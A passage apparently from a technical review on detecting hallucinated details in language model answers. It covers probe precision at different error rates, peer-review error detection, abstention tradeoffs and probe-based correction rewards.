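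The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The summaries had fewer planted examples to train on, and their annotation rules differed, which may help explain the 0.17. All the errors also conflicted with a supplied source, so the results may not carry over to facts a model has to recall. Still, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar drop when they moved from HaluEval's ready-made answers to a model's own.

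*HalluPeer* (2026) tested language models trained to find errors planted in scientific peer reviews, with more encouraging results. In 1,161 genuine reviews, annotators had found 20 errors, and a detector built on Qwen3-32B caught all of them. Training on planted errors can therefore teach a model to find natural ones, at least if the model is large, reads the text, and has all or part of its weights fine-tuned for the task. But the detector also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about one flag in 14 was right.

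### How many flags are right

The same problem affects probes that check single details. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues caught about 70% of the wrong details in long answers. For 1,000 details, the share of flags that are right would vary with the error rate as follows:

| Share of details that are wrong | Wrong details flagged | Sound details flagged | Flags that are right |
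|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 44% |
| 30% | 210 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 75% |

If 2% of details are wrong, only one flag in eight is right. To make half the flags right, the probe would have to catch the same 14 errors while flagging only 14 sound details, a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Its flags would therefore become less reliable as the answering model improves, unless its false-alarm rate also fell.

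Flags can save work even when only one in eight is correct. In an answer with 50 details, a reader would check about six flagged details instead of all 50, but would miss 30% of the errors. Errors that the model recalls confidently may make up a disproportionate share of those missed, though Obeso and colleagues did not sort errors by confidence.

Gupta and Buscaldi used a simple probe to detect where errors begin in SmolLM2's answers. These starting points made up 2.4% of tokens. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, but at the threshold they used, it caught 39% of those tokens and only 32% of its flags were correct.

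Acting on the flags automatically involves the same tradeoff. Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. Per 1,000 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 212 to 96.

In practice, a detector must find the details before it can judge them, but Obeso and colleagues scored only phrases that Claude had already picked out. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the same collection of questions but trained one probe to locate factual details and another to judge them. They found this division essential for catching errors reliably. When the second probe flags a detail, the model can keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores serve as rewards for further training.

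The full system, which chooses the best of 32 attempted corrections, cut Gemma-3-12B's hallucination rate by 58%. Training the model to make fewer errors in the first place accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction, and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
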